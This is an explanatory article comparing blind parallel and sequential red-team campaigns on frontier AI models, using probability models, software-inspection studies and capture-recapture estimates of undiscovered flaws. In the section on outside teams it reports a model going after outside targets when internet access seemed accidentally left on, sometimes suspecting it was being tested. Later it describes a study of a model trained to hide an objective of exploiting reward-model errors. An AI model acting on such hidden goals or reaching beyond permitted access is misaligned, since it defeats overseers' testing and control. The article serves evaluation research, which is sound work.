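# Blind parallel red teams versus sequential review of frontier AI models

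## Two ways to have several teams test one model

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. Armies and computer security firms did it long before AI developers. In AI, a red team is a group that a developer or a government asks to find ways a model can fail or be misused. The group acts as an adversary would, or sometimes as a very persistent user. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) often ask several red teams to test the same model around its release.

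Several teams can test a model at the same time without seeing each other's findings, or they can take turns, with each team reading the earlier teams' reports. The choice affects which weaknesses they find and how much confidence an "all clear" from the last team justifies.

### What a campaign consists of

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a campaign as a test of one model or system with a set scope. The developer's own staff first decide which harms to prioritize, based on what they expect the model to be able to do and what went wrong with earlier models. Outside testers later refine or widen these priorities. So even a team that has seen no other team's findings usually starts from the developer's priorities.

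The developer then picks a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during development. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards can show what the model is able to do, but not whether the planned safeguards hold. The testers' level of access matters as much as the version. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, lists three levels of access that outside testers had to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025: the ordinary interface with its filters on, the same interface with the filters off, and a "helpful-only" model without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, a team with only the ordinary interface may never learn that the model would have given one. The brief sets out which areas each team should test and how to write up its findings.

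Teams return findings, which are reports of suspected flaws. A flaw is a weakness the model really has, whether or not anyone has found it. Some findings turn out to be mistakes, and some duplicate another team's. Teams also deliver verdicts, which are overall judgements such as a severity rating or "no serious problem found". In the next step, called adjudication, someone (commonly the developer) decides which findings are real, which describe the same flaw, and how serious each one is. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI asked outside testers to submit the full record of each attack so that its staff could reproduce it. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release.) OpenAI's staff then rated each jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, by how much forbidden help it unlocked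 and whether the model still worked well under attack.

The developer then makes repairs and decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Repairs change what the teams tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, could not run the tests needed to verify that final configuration itself.

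The government testers that appear most often in developers' accounts are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The developer's own red team also tests the model, as do outside evaluators including nonprofits, security firms and research organisations. The Future of Life Institute counts nine outside testers for GPT-5, including both governments' institutes. The developer chooses whom to let in, and the testers change from model to model. For example, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, though the two had previously worked together.

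Of the nine testers on the GPT-5 list, five worked on biological risks in some form, while Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour and Microsoft's red team covered psychosocial harms, among other things. Two teams can find the same flaw only where their assignments overlap, and the choice between the two designs matters most there.

### One campaign, run both ways

In a blind parallel design, several teams test the same model version at the same time, and none sees another's findings until all have reported. In a sequential design, the teams test one after another, and each later team receives the earlier teams' results.

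Suppose a developer asks a government institute, a security firm and a university lab to get a new model past its safeguards and obtain help with a cyberattack. Suppose also that the safeguards have ten flaws, a number that nobody knows. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

In a blind parallel campaign, the developer freezes the checkpoint, gives all three teams the same access, brief and closing date, and passes nothing between them. The institute finds four flaws. The firm also finds four, including two that the institute found. The lab reports one false alarm and three flaws that also appear in another team's report. After all three teams have reported, the adjudicator combines their twelve findings, removes the false alarm and five repeats, and is left with six flaws. Coverage, the share of the system's flaws that at least one team has found, is six out of ten, or 60 per cent.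 The adjudicator cannot calculate this without knowing the total, but can see that more than one team found four of the six flaws. The adjudicator also has three verdicts, each reached without knowledge of the others.

When the same campaign is run in sequence, the institute goes first, finds its four flaws and rates the safeguards "adequate after repairs". The developer gives that report to the firm, which saves the days it would have spent rediscovering those flaws. The firm can try variations on them or test parts of the system that the institute never touched, and it may well find more new flaws than it would have on its own. It may also do worse, because the report draws its attention to the places where the institute succeeded, and the word "adequate" suggests that little is left to find. The lab then receives both reports. The developer ends up with a single list of flaws, built up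 team by team, with few duplicates.

That list contains hardly any overlap, and any overlap means something different. If the firm reproduces a flaw it has read about, the developer learns that the flaw is real and that the description is good enough to follow, but not how easily someone who hadn't read about the flaw would have found it.

In a sequential review, the developer must also decide whether to fix flaws between teams. If the firm starts after the developer has fixed the four flaws the institute found, it can usefully test the fixes, but it is testing a different model. If the developer leaves the flaws in place, both teams test the same model and their results are comparable. In many real campaigns, the developer probably makes some fixes while a team is still testing. A comparison of the two designs would have to hold repairs constant, or it would mix up the effect of reading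 a report with the effect of attacking a repaired model.

### What a team can be kept from knowing

In a comparison of red-team designs, "blind" describes only what a team knows about earlier or parallel testing. The word has a different meaning in penetration testing, where a company hires people to break into its own computer systems. In a blind penetration test, the testers start with little or no information about the target, as an outside attacker would. In a double-blind test, the company's defenders also do not know about the test, so it shows whether they notice an intruder. A red team can be blind to other testing and still know the model in detail. OpenAI gave outside jailbreak testers of GPT-6 Astra what it calls grey-box access, which included feedback on which stage of the safeguards a request had failed at.

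There are four things that a developer can show to a team or hold back, and they do not have to travel together.

Other teams' findings consist of prompts that worked, transcripts, and the points at which a filter let something through, all of which a team can reproduce and build on. Other teams' verdicts are opinions that contain no techniques, so they give the reader little to work with. They also risk anchoring, the tendency of a conclusion seen first to influence a later judgement. The developer's own results are a mixture of findings and verdicts, since they include test scores, jailbreaks that staff have found, and often a conclusion about whether the model has crossed some threshold of danger. A list of areas already covered, such as "long conversations, translated requests, role-play", shows a team where others have looked but not what they found.

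A developer could give three teams a list of areas to test, so that they do not all spend the first week on the same public jailbreaks, and withhold each team's findings and verdicts from the others until all have reported. Whether to call this blind is partly a matter of taste, though strictly it is not, because the list influences where the teams look.

Even a strictly blind design still leaks some information. OpenAI describes a process of rapid repair during Astra's testing period. When several teams test at once, such a repair can reveal one team's success to another, because a team whose attack stops working can guess why. Freezing the checkpoint and its safeguards prevents this but leaves known holes open until the campaign ends. Knowledge from earlier work in the field is harder to exclude. Astra's private testers had worked with OpenAI across several launches, and OpenAI counts their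 familiarity with its policies and safeguards as an advantage. UK AISI built one of its Astra tests on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

### What the outside team is for

How much an outside team should see depends on what the developer wants it to do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, distinguishes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Since no agreed standards exist, the Forum presents them as a description of what its members do or have considered.

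Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The outside team may re-run the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure what they are supposed to, or go through the whole argument from results to the claim that the model is safe. All of this requires seeing earlier work, so confirmation is sequential by nature. To re-run a test, the assessor needs the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors mostly re-run results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and somebody has to know the results to pick those out. An assessor could still be partly blinded by receiving the procedure without the score, running the test, and comparing numbers afterwards. But a reviewer of the whole safety argument has to read its conclusion, because that is what they are reviewing.

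Robustness means testing a safety claim with different methods from the developer's, chosen by the outside team. The Forum argues that confidence in a result rises when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This reasoning favours a blind design, because agreement is weaker evidence when the teams have read each other's reports. But the Forum asks only for independent methods and judgement, and doesn't require teams to be unaware of earlier results. For adversarial testing, which it places under robustness, it suggests that testers may receive "documentation of known vulnerabilities to avoid redundant effort". This makes the testing partly sequential, even though robustness is the function that most needs independence, and the Forum does not discuss the tension. Sharing known vulnerabilities is sensible if the aim is to find as many new flaws as possible,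 but less so if the aim is to learn whether a second team, starting fresh, would find the same ones.

One team's method can reveal behavior that another's does not, as happened with Astra. OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target beside very hard hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked it. UK AISI built a simulation in which earlier attempts at a hacking challenge had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so UK AISI is unsure how far the result would carry over to real systems. OpenAI had also warned that its own test gave limited evidence about other tasks.

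In supplementation, the simplest of the functions, a developer brings in an expert it lacks, such as a virologist or a specialist in industrial control systems, often to design a test. The expert is extending the developer's work and so needs to know what it has already done. Blinding is of little use here unless the developer hires two such experts for the same question.

European rules also lean towards showing evaluators earlier results. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give independent outside evaluators adequate information, such as past model evaluation results. This fairly clearly covers the developer's own results, but it is much less clear whether it covers another outside team's findings from the same campaign.

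### What developers disclose

System cards now give fairly detailed accounts of who tested a model and what they found. For Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes work by UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio (biological risks), Irregular (hacking ability), Gray Swan (attacks through instructions hidden in web pages or files) and four private red-teaming organisations that it does not name. It also reports some of the limits on the testing, such as Apollo's three-day testing period. The teams did not all test the same version of the model. Apollo had a near-final version, while SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards.

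The four unnamed organisations come closest to the imaginary campaign, because all four were looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that none of them found one that met its criteria for severity. How reassuring that is depends heavily on the design of the testing. Four teams that failed independently, each with its own methods, are stronger evidence than four that knew the others had found nothing. OpenAI does not say whether the four worked at the same time or saw each other's results, and it does not say this for the testers it names either.

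Published accounts of testing on 2025 models gave similar or less detail. Google DeepMind did not name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but said that they chose their own methods and that its internal experts then rated the severity of their findings. Anthropic received summaries of outside teams' initial findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared them with its own investigations. Both accounts describe what testers reported to the developer, but not what information, if any, testers shared with each other.

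No published study appears to have run both designs on the same frontier model and compared the results. Such a study would need two sets of similar teams, one frozen checkpoint and an independent list of the model's flaws to score the teams against, perhaps flaws the developer had planted. The closest evidence comes from software inspection, security testing, medical screening, forensic science and peer review, where several people have long examined the same object. That evidence applies only in part, because a document or an X-ray stays the same from one reader to the next, while a model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries and its developer may have repaired it between reviews.

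## How much a second independent team finds

In the invented campaign, the security firm found four of the ten flaws, but two were already in the institute's report. The firm therefore raised coverage from 40 to 60 per cent, whereas four new flaws would have raised it to 80 per cent. Basic probability can be used to estimate how many of a second blind team's findings will be repeats, but the usual estimate is too low because it treats all flaws as equally easy to find.

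### The simple formula

Suppose that every team has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw, and that one team's luck with a flaw has no bearing on another's. One team misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, two teams both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n teams all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one team finds whatever they do not all miss, so the expected coverage is

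1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.4, as for the institute and the firm, two teams should find 64 per cent of the flaws and three teams 78 per cent. Each new team finds the same share of whatever is left, so the gains shrink but never reach zero. If the teams differ in skill, the share they all miss is the product of the shares each one misses. A team that finds half the flaws and a team that finds a fifth would together miss 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

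Besides blindness, the formula assumes that the model doesn't change during testing, that finding one flaw doesn't affect how hard the others are to find, and that all flaws are equally hard to find. The last assumption causes the most error.

### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Software engineering has a theory of why independent teams make the same errors. In N-version programming, engineers write several versions of a program separately, run them side by side and take the majority output. This protects against errors only if the versions fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled the case where some inputs are harder to handle than others, and found that even versions written in complete isolation tend to fail together, because the hard inputs are hard for everyone.

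Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the argument from writing programs to looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to red teaming. They give each fault i its own probability, θ(i), that a search will miss it, so two separate searches of the same kind both miss it with probability θ(i)². The simple formula uses the square of the average θ, which is smaller than the average of these squares by exactly the variance of θ, a measure of how much the faults differ in difficulty. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, and they think this is not true of any real search method.

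If one team misses a flaw, that flaw is probably hard to find, so a second team is more likely than usual to miss it too. This holds even if the teams have never met and share no sources.

Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding versions always helps a voting system or whether some number is best, since a wrong majority can outvote a correct version. In red teaming, by contrast, one team's genuine finding is enough, so adding another team can never lower coverage, though it may add false alarms.

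### Forty flaws, half of them hard

Suppose a model has forty flaws, twenty easy to find and twenty hard. Each team has a 0.8 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one. These figures are also invented. On average, one team finds 16 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, 18 in all, a rate of 0.45. The table compares what the simple formula predicts from that average rate with what blind teams would find.

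| Blind teams | Flaws found, predicted from the average rate | Flaws found, with difficulty taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 27.9 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 26.8 |

The second team adds 5 flaws, about half of the 9.9 that the formula predicts. It is as good as the first team and also reports 18 flaws, but 13 of them are repeats. When it starts, 22 flaws are undiscovered, and 18 of those are hard to find, so its average chance of finding each one is 23 per cent, below the 45 per cent that the formula assumes.

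The same problem affects verdicts. OpenAI's four unnamed testing organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met its severity criteria. If one existed and each organisation had a 10% chance of finding it, all four would have missed it about two-thirds of the time, even if they worked independently.

Now suppose that the second team gets the first team's list, skips everything on it and uses the time saved to look for other flaws. If that gives it two tries at each remaining flaw, the two teams find about 25.3 flaws in total, the same as three blind teams. That is 2.3 more than two blind teams find with the same combined budget.

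This result depends on some generous assumptions. Two tries per remaining flaw is slightly too many. If effort spreads evenly over the flaws, skipping 18 of 40 frees enough for about 1.8 tries each, and the total falls to 24.9. A team can't aim directly at flaws that nobody has found, so "tries" stands for attention to the areas where they lie. The result also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, even when the first has failed, that the first team's findings are all real, since the second team doesn't recheck them, and that reading the list doesn't narrow the second team's search. If the saved time adds nothing beyond a single try per flaw, the total goes back to 23.0. The sequential design then finds no more flaws than the blind one, and the developer loses the overlap between the teams.

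### Choosing a team that looks differently

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods, so that flaws that are hard for one team to find may not be hard for another. Whether the simple formula holds then depends on the covariance between the two teams' difficulties, which measures how they rise and fall together across flaws. Two teams find fewer flaws than the formula predicts if the covariance is positive, as many if it is zero, and more if it is negative, meaning that each team tends to be strong where the other is weak.

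In the forty-flaw example, a second team with the opposite strengths (0.1 on the first team's easy flaws and 0.8 on its hard ones) would also find 18 flaws by itself, but the two together would find 32.8. Even a much weaker second team can add more new flaws than a copy of the first. A team that finds one in ten of the easy flaws and four in ten of the hard ones would find only 10 by itself, but it would add 7.6 new ones to the first team's total, compared with 5 from a team with the first team's skills. A developer who chose between these two teams by how many flaws each found last time would pick the one that adds fewer new flaws.

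Littlewood and colleagues concede that negative covariance is unlikely in practice for separately written programs. They think it is more plausible for fault finding, where an engineer can choose between methods as different as running a program and reading its code. For the same reason, they expect most people to switch methods when one stops finding faults, before trying harder with the first. They also note that a method can find many faults without making a program much safer if those faults seldom cause failures. The same mathematics applies if each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure. A red team that finds many trivial jailbreaks may do little for safety, and a second team of the same kind will mostly find more of them.

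### What it costs not to coordinate

*Parallel Bayesian Search with no Coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2019) works out how much separate teams can lose by duplicating each other's work in an idealised search. Several people look for a treasure hidden in one of many boxes, and they know which boxes are likelier to hold it. At each step, everyone opens a box. With perfect coordination, no two people open the same box, whereas without it, each person chooses at random, following a rule that all of them know.

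They proved that a simple rule of this sort takes, on average, at most 4 × (1 − 1/(k + 1))² times as long as the best coordinated search by k people, plus a small constant. This factor is about 1.8 for two searchers and 2.25 for three, and it never exceeds four. Two coordinated searchers take roughly half as long as one, so in the worst case two uncoordinated searchers are only slightly faster than one.

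In the model, a searcher who opens the right box always sees the treasure, so checking a box again finds nothing new. A red team can try the right kind of attack and still miss the flaw, so some repetition is useful. But the searchers in the proof spread out on purpose, while real teams may all begin with the best-known jailbreaks unless the developer gives them a list of areas or different assignments.

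### Nine teams and one document

Software engineers have measured how much additional blind teams find. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, proposed giving the same requirements document, which sets out what a planned system must do, to N independent teams of inspectors. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted a known number of faults in the requirements document for a railway traffic control system and gave it to nine teams of three students. A single team found 35.1 per cent of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8 per cent.

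Those two figures come from *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, who ran further experiments with students in Israel, using short documents for a costume shop and a missile launcher. The last column of the table gives the simple formula's result for each single-team rate.

| Document and inspectors | Teams | One team | All teams together | Simple formula |
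|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 8 | 36% | 76.4% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 88% |

Extra teams helped a great deal in every experiment, but always by much less than the formula predicted. In one costume-shop test with seven teams and 18 planted faults, three faults went undetected, and none of the others was found by all seven teams.

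Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which the easiest fault has a 0.9 chance of discovery, the chance falls steadily for harder faults, and some faults have no chance of being found. These undiscoverable faults made up about a fifth of the total for final-year students and about two fifths for beginners. On the final-year curve, a second team raises coverage from 36 to about 50 per cent, whereas the simple formula gives 59. Adding more teams of the same kind would never raise coverage above 80 per cent. Kantorowitz and colleagues treat this ceiling as a measure of expertise, which suggests that a developer who has already hired several similar teams would do better to look for a more expert one.

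Teams given 20 minutes with the costume-shop document and teams given 40 had roughly the same coverage, so extra time did not raise coverage the way extra teams did. But the document was two pages long, and a team can't exhaust a frontier model in 20 minutes. The faults were also planted, so the percentages apply to real faults only as far as the planted ones resemble them. An experiment with professional developers at Lucent compared repeated inspections run in parallel and in sequence, and it is mostly relevant to what later teams do with earlier results.

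### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted version.

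Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done using the angle they form at one of the points. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is in the middle and zero when it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these shared errors to gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, and found nothing in the specification that would explain them. The shared errors did not follow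 the students' backgrounds either. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

In red-teaming terms, these are shared blind spots, flaws that all teams tend to miss for the same reason. Hiring teams from different institutions may not remove them. Writing a program isn't the same as attacking one, though, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set, and stressed that several versions might still be worth having. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Some fifteen years later, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001)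 reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity*. They called the independence assumption untenable, but found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

One published exercise comes close to a blind parallel test of a language model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective that it hid from users, which was to exploit errors in reward models (the automated graders that developers use in training) even when this made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

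Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data, and between them they analyzed the model's internal workings, tried adversarial prompts and searched the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

Four teams and one flaw are too small a sample for a reliable estimate, but the exercise does show how an average can mislead. Three of the four teams succeeded, a rate of 0.75, and the simple formula would then give two teams a 94 per cent chance of finding the objective. Two teams that can only send prompts are unlikely to do that well. Teams with the weights and data could find the flaw, but it may have been nearly impossible to find without them. Outside testers often have only limited access, so adding a second team with the same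 restrictions may do little to improve a developer's chance of finding flaws of this kind.

### When every team uses the same AI

Red teams increasingly use AI models, for instance to write attacks or read code. The same tools have revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so easy to produce that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Repeating a search has also become easier, but running the same model twice isn't equivalent to using two independent teams.

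Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured how much a second run adds when AI agents look for security vulnerabilities in code. They tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, twice each, on about 150 files of a real product whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. A further review confirmed which reports were real and merged duplicates. The 48 runs together found 265 distinct vulnerabilities.

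Two runs of the same model on the same code did not find exactly the same flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of flaws that both runs found divided by the number that at least one found. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. If both runs find the same number of flaws, the second adds between 9 and 48 per cent to the first run's total. Random variation alone therefore makes a second run worthwhile, at least for some models.

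A second run still adds less than the simple formula predicts. The best performer, GLM-5.3, found 121 flaws per run on average, or 46 per cent of the 265 known flaws. The formula predicts 187 for two runs, but the two runs found 160. The real shortfall is probably larger, because the 265 leaves out flaws that no run found. Capture-recapture methods estimate the number of missed flaws from the overlap between runs.

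Other models found some of the flaws that were missed. The 160 flaws, the most that any model found in two runs, were 60 per cent of the total of 265, and 38 of the 265 came from one model only. This is partly a matter of effort, since 48 runs will find more than two whatever the models. But the mix of flaws also differed between models, and even between sets of instructions. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models a map of how the program's functions call each other, the models reported fewer secrets left in log files and more flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. That looks like the deliberate variety of Littlewood and Miller, and it may be easy to arrange.

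The 48 runs found 776 defects, including both ordinary bugs and security flaws. The study as a whole confirmed 65 more that none of these runs had reported. These counts come from a single product, and the models ran in different software, so the counts can't distinguish a model's blind spots from those of its tools.

The study did not test human teams that share a model, so applying its results to red teaming is partly inference. If two teams rely on the same model to do the searching, their results should resemble two runs of that model more than the work of two separate groups, though each team's own ideas and prompts would add some variety. Sharing a model matters less if the teams use it only to carry out attacks they thought of themselves.

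Teams can also miss the same flaws because of how they check their findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own reports and drop those it no longer judged correct. This removed many false alarms, but also about one in ten of the real defects the models had found. Two teams that filter their findings through the same model could discard the same real flaw after both had found it.

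In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) planted one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in files of code and asked five models to name every type present. In C, C++ and JavaScript, all five models shared another weakness, naming a much smaller proportion of the types when a file had nine vulnerabilities than when it had one. The proportion named by the strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 94 per cent to 46 per cent in C. The pattern did not hold in Python.

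This violates another of the simple formula's assumptions, that a flaw is equally easy to find no matter how many others there are. Pushkar and colleagues did not measure whether the five models missed the same flaws, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, well behind current ones. But if a tool tends to stop after a few successes, a second team using it blind may stop at about the same point. A team that knows which flaws to ignore, or that receives the code with the obvious ones already fixed, might find more with the same tool.

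## Estimating what is still undiscovered from the overlap between blind teams

A blind campaign produces many duplicate findings. In the forty-flaw example, 13 of the second team's 18 findings repeated the first team's. But the developer can use those repeats to estimate how many flaws neither team found, with a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed to count wild animals.

### From marked animals to flaws

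To estimate the size of an animal population, a biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. As Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, the method assumes that marked animals make up the same share of the second batch as of the whole population. If many animals in the second batch are marked, the population is probably small.

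In red teaming, the first team's findings are the marked animals. Let N be the unknown number of flaws, n1 the number that the first team finds, n2 the number that the second team finds, and m the number that both find. The first team has marked n1 of the N flaws. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, the marked share of them, m / n2, should be close to n1 / N. Rearranging this gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

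N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In the imaginary campaign with ten flaws, the institute and the firm each found four, two of which were the same. The estimated total is 4 × 4 / 2, or 8. The teams found six different flaws, which would leave about two undiscovered, but four actually remained. Luck matters a lot with numbers this small. If the teams had shared one flaw, the estimate would have been 16, and if they had shared three, it would have been about 5.

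### What the estimate assumes

The formula works only if both teams search the same, unchanged set of flaws, neither team's findings influence the other's, and all flaws are equally easy to find. Someone must also be able to tell when two findings describe the same flaw. The teams may differ in skill, because a weaker second team finds fewer flaws overall and fewer of the first team's flaws in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out.

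A second team that has read the first team's report is no longer independent. If it skips every reported flaw, m is zero and the formula is undefined. If it reproduces every reported flaw and then searches for more, m equals n1 and the formula gives n2, the number of flaws already known, as if nothing were left to find. Either way, the result depends on how the team used the report rather than on how many flaws the model has.

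The table applies the formula to different second teams in the forty-flaw example. The first team finds 18 flaws each time.

| Second team | Flaws it finds | Shared with first team | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, same strengths | 18 | 13 | 25 |
| Blind, opposite strengths | 18 | 3.2 | 101 |
| Blind, same strengths, after the developer has repaired half of the first team's flaws | 11.5 | 6.5 | 32 |
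| Has read the report and skips what is on it | 5 | 0 | none |
| Has read the report, reproduces what is on it, then searches | 23 | 18 | 23 |

The estimate of 32 in the row with repairs is closer to the true 40 than the 25 above it, but only by accident. The repairs removed flaws that both teams would have found, and the smaller overlap raised the formula's estimate of undiscovered flaws.

A developer can also estimate the total from a sequence of teams, but this requires stronger assumptions. Biologists who remove the animals they catch can estimate a population from how quickly the catch falls. Similarly, if the first team finds 18 flaws and the second, skipping those, finds 5 new ones, the estimate is 18² / (18 − 5), again about 25. This assumes that the second team searches with the same skill, effort and methods as the first. But a team that has read the first team's report should use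 the time it saves differently. If it gets two tries at each remaining flaw, it finds 7.3 new ones and the estimate rises to 30, though the AI model is the same.

### Why uneven difficulty makes the estimate too low

In the forty-flaw example, two blind teams with the same strengths find 23 different flaws between them. Their overlap gives an estimate of 25 flaws in total, which suggests that about 2 are still undiscovered, when the actual number is 17.

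The first team's list is not a fair sample, because 16 of its 18 flaws are easy to find. The second team finds 13 of those 18, or 72 per cent, and the formula uses this as the second team's success rate on the whole model. Its real success rate is 45 per cent. Dividing 18 by 0.72 gives an estimate of 25 flaws, whereas dividing by 0.45 gives the correct total of 40.

For teams with the same strengths, the estimate comes out on average at about

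N × p² / (p² + V)

where p is a team's average chance of finding a flaw and V is the variance of that chance from one flaw to another. This is the same variance that, in the work of Littlewood and colleagues, makes a second team less useful than the simple formula predicts. In the example, p² is 0.2025 and V is 0.1225, which gives 24.9. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate is too low unless all flaws are equally hard to find.

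If the teams have different strengths, the covariance between their chances of finding each flaw replaces V and can be negative. In the table, the team with opposite strengths produces an estimate of 101. So a developer who deliberately hires a team that searches differently can no longer assume that the estimate is too low.

The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator in 1987 for populations in which some animals are harder to catch than others. It uses the number of flaws that exactly one team found, f1, and the number that exactly two teams found, f2. The idea is that flaws that only one team found are most like the flaws that nobody found. In a version adjusted for a small number of teams, t, the number of flaws that all of them missed is at least about

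(t − 1) / t × f1² / (2 × f2)

This holds on average for any mix of easy and hard flaws if the teams are independent and have similar strengths. The two sides are equal only if all flaws are equally hard to find, so the result is best read as a lower bound. In the forty-flaw example, four blind teams would find 26.8 flaws on average. Only one team would find 6.3 of these, and exactly two would find 4.0. The formula then gives at least 3.7 undiscovered flaws, while the real number is 13.2. A developer can treat a high estimate as a reason to continue testing, but a low one is not a good reason to stop. Flaws that no team of this kind could find, like those in the curve that Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted to their inspection results, have no effect on the overlap.

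### Tests against known defect counts

Briand and colleagues tested these methods with data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each inspector had worked alone on requirements documents that contained between 15 and 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two to six inspectors, calculated each group's estimates, and compared them with the true counts.

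With two inspectors, the median estimate from a model of the Lincoln-Petersen type was 45 per cent too low, and with three it was 34 per cent too low. (The estimate for the forty-flaw example is 38 per cent too low.) Briand and colleagues accepted errors of up to 20 per cent, and concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the methods that allow for uneven difficulty did best. Of these, they recommended the jackknife, which, like Chao's estimator, uses the number of inspectors who found each defect.

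Chao's estimators were often more accurate, but they occasionally gave extreme overestimates, especially with few inspectors. The version for defects that vary in how hard they are to find also can't be calculated if no defect was found by exactly two inspectors. With four inspectors and fewer than 12 defects, this happened about a fifth of the time. That could be a problem for red teams, since a campaign that counts only severe jailbreaks may well find fewer than 12.

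Briand and colleagues tried scaling each estimate up by the error in earlier inspections, but rejected the method for small groups. With two inspectors, it made the jackknife estimates nearly four times as variable, and estimates for individual documents were still well above or below the true count. A developer who used the error in one campaign to correct the estimate from the next would probably have the same problem.

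In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain. Their participants looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The estimates improved when the researchers sorted the mistakes by how many people had found them and estimated each group separately. But according to Briand and colleagues, one way of sorting still produced underestimates and another produced overestimates.

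El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) got more encouraging results. In *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, they simulated code inspections and found that an estimator that allows for differences in skill between the two inspectors always gives an answer. Using it also led to better decisions than never reinspecting. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the NASA results, because deciding whether to inspect again requires only a rough estimate. But real inspectors are less likely than simulated ones to fit a method's assumptions.

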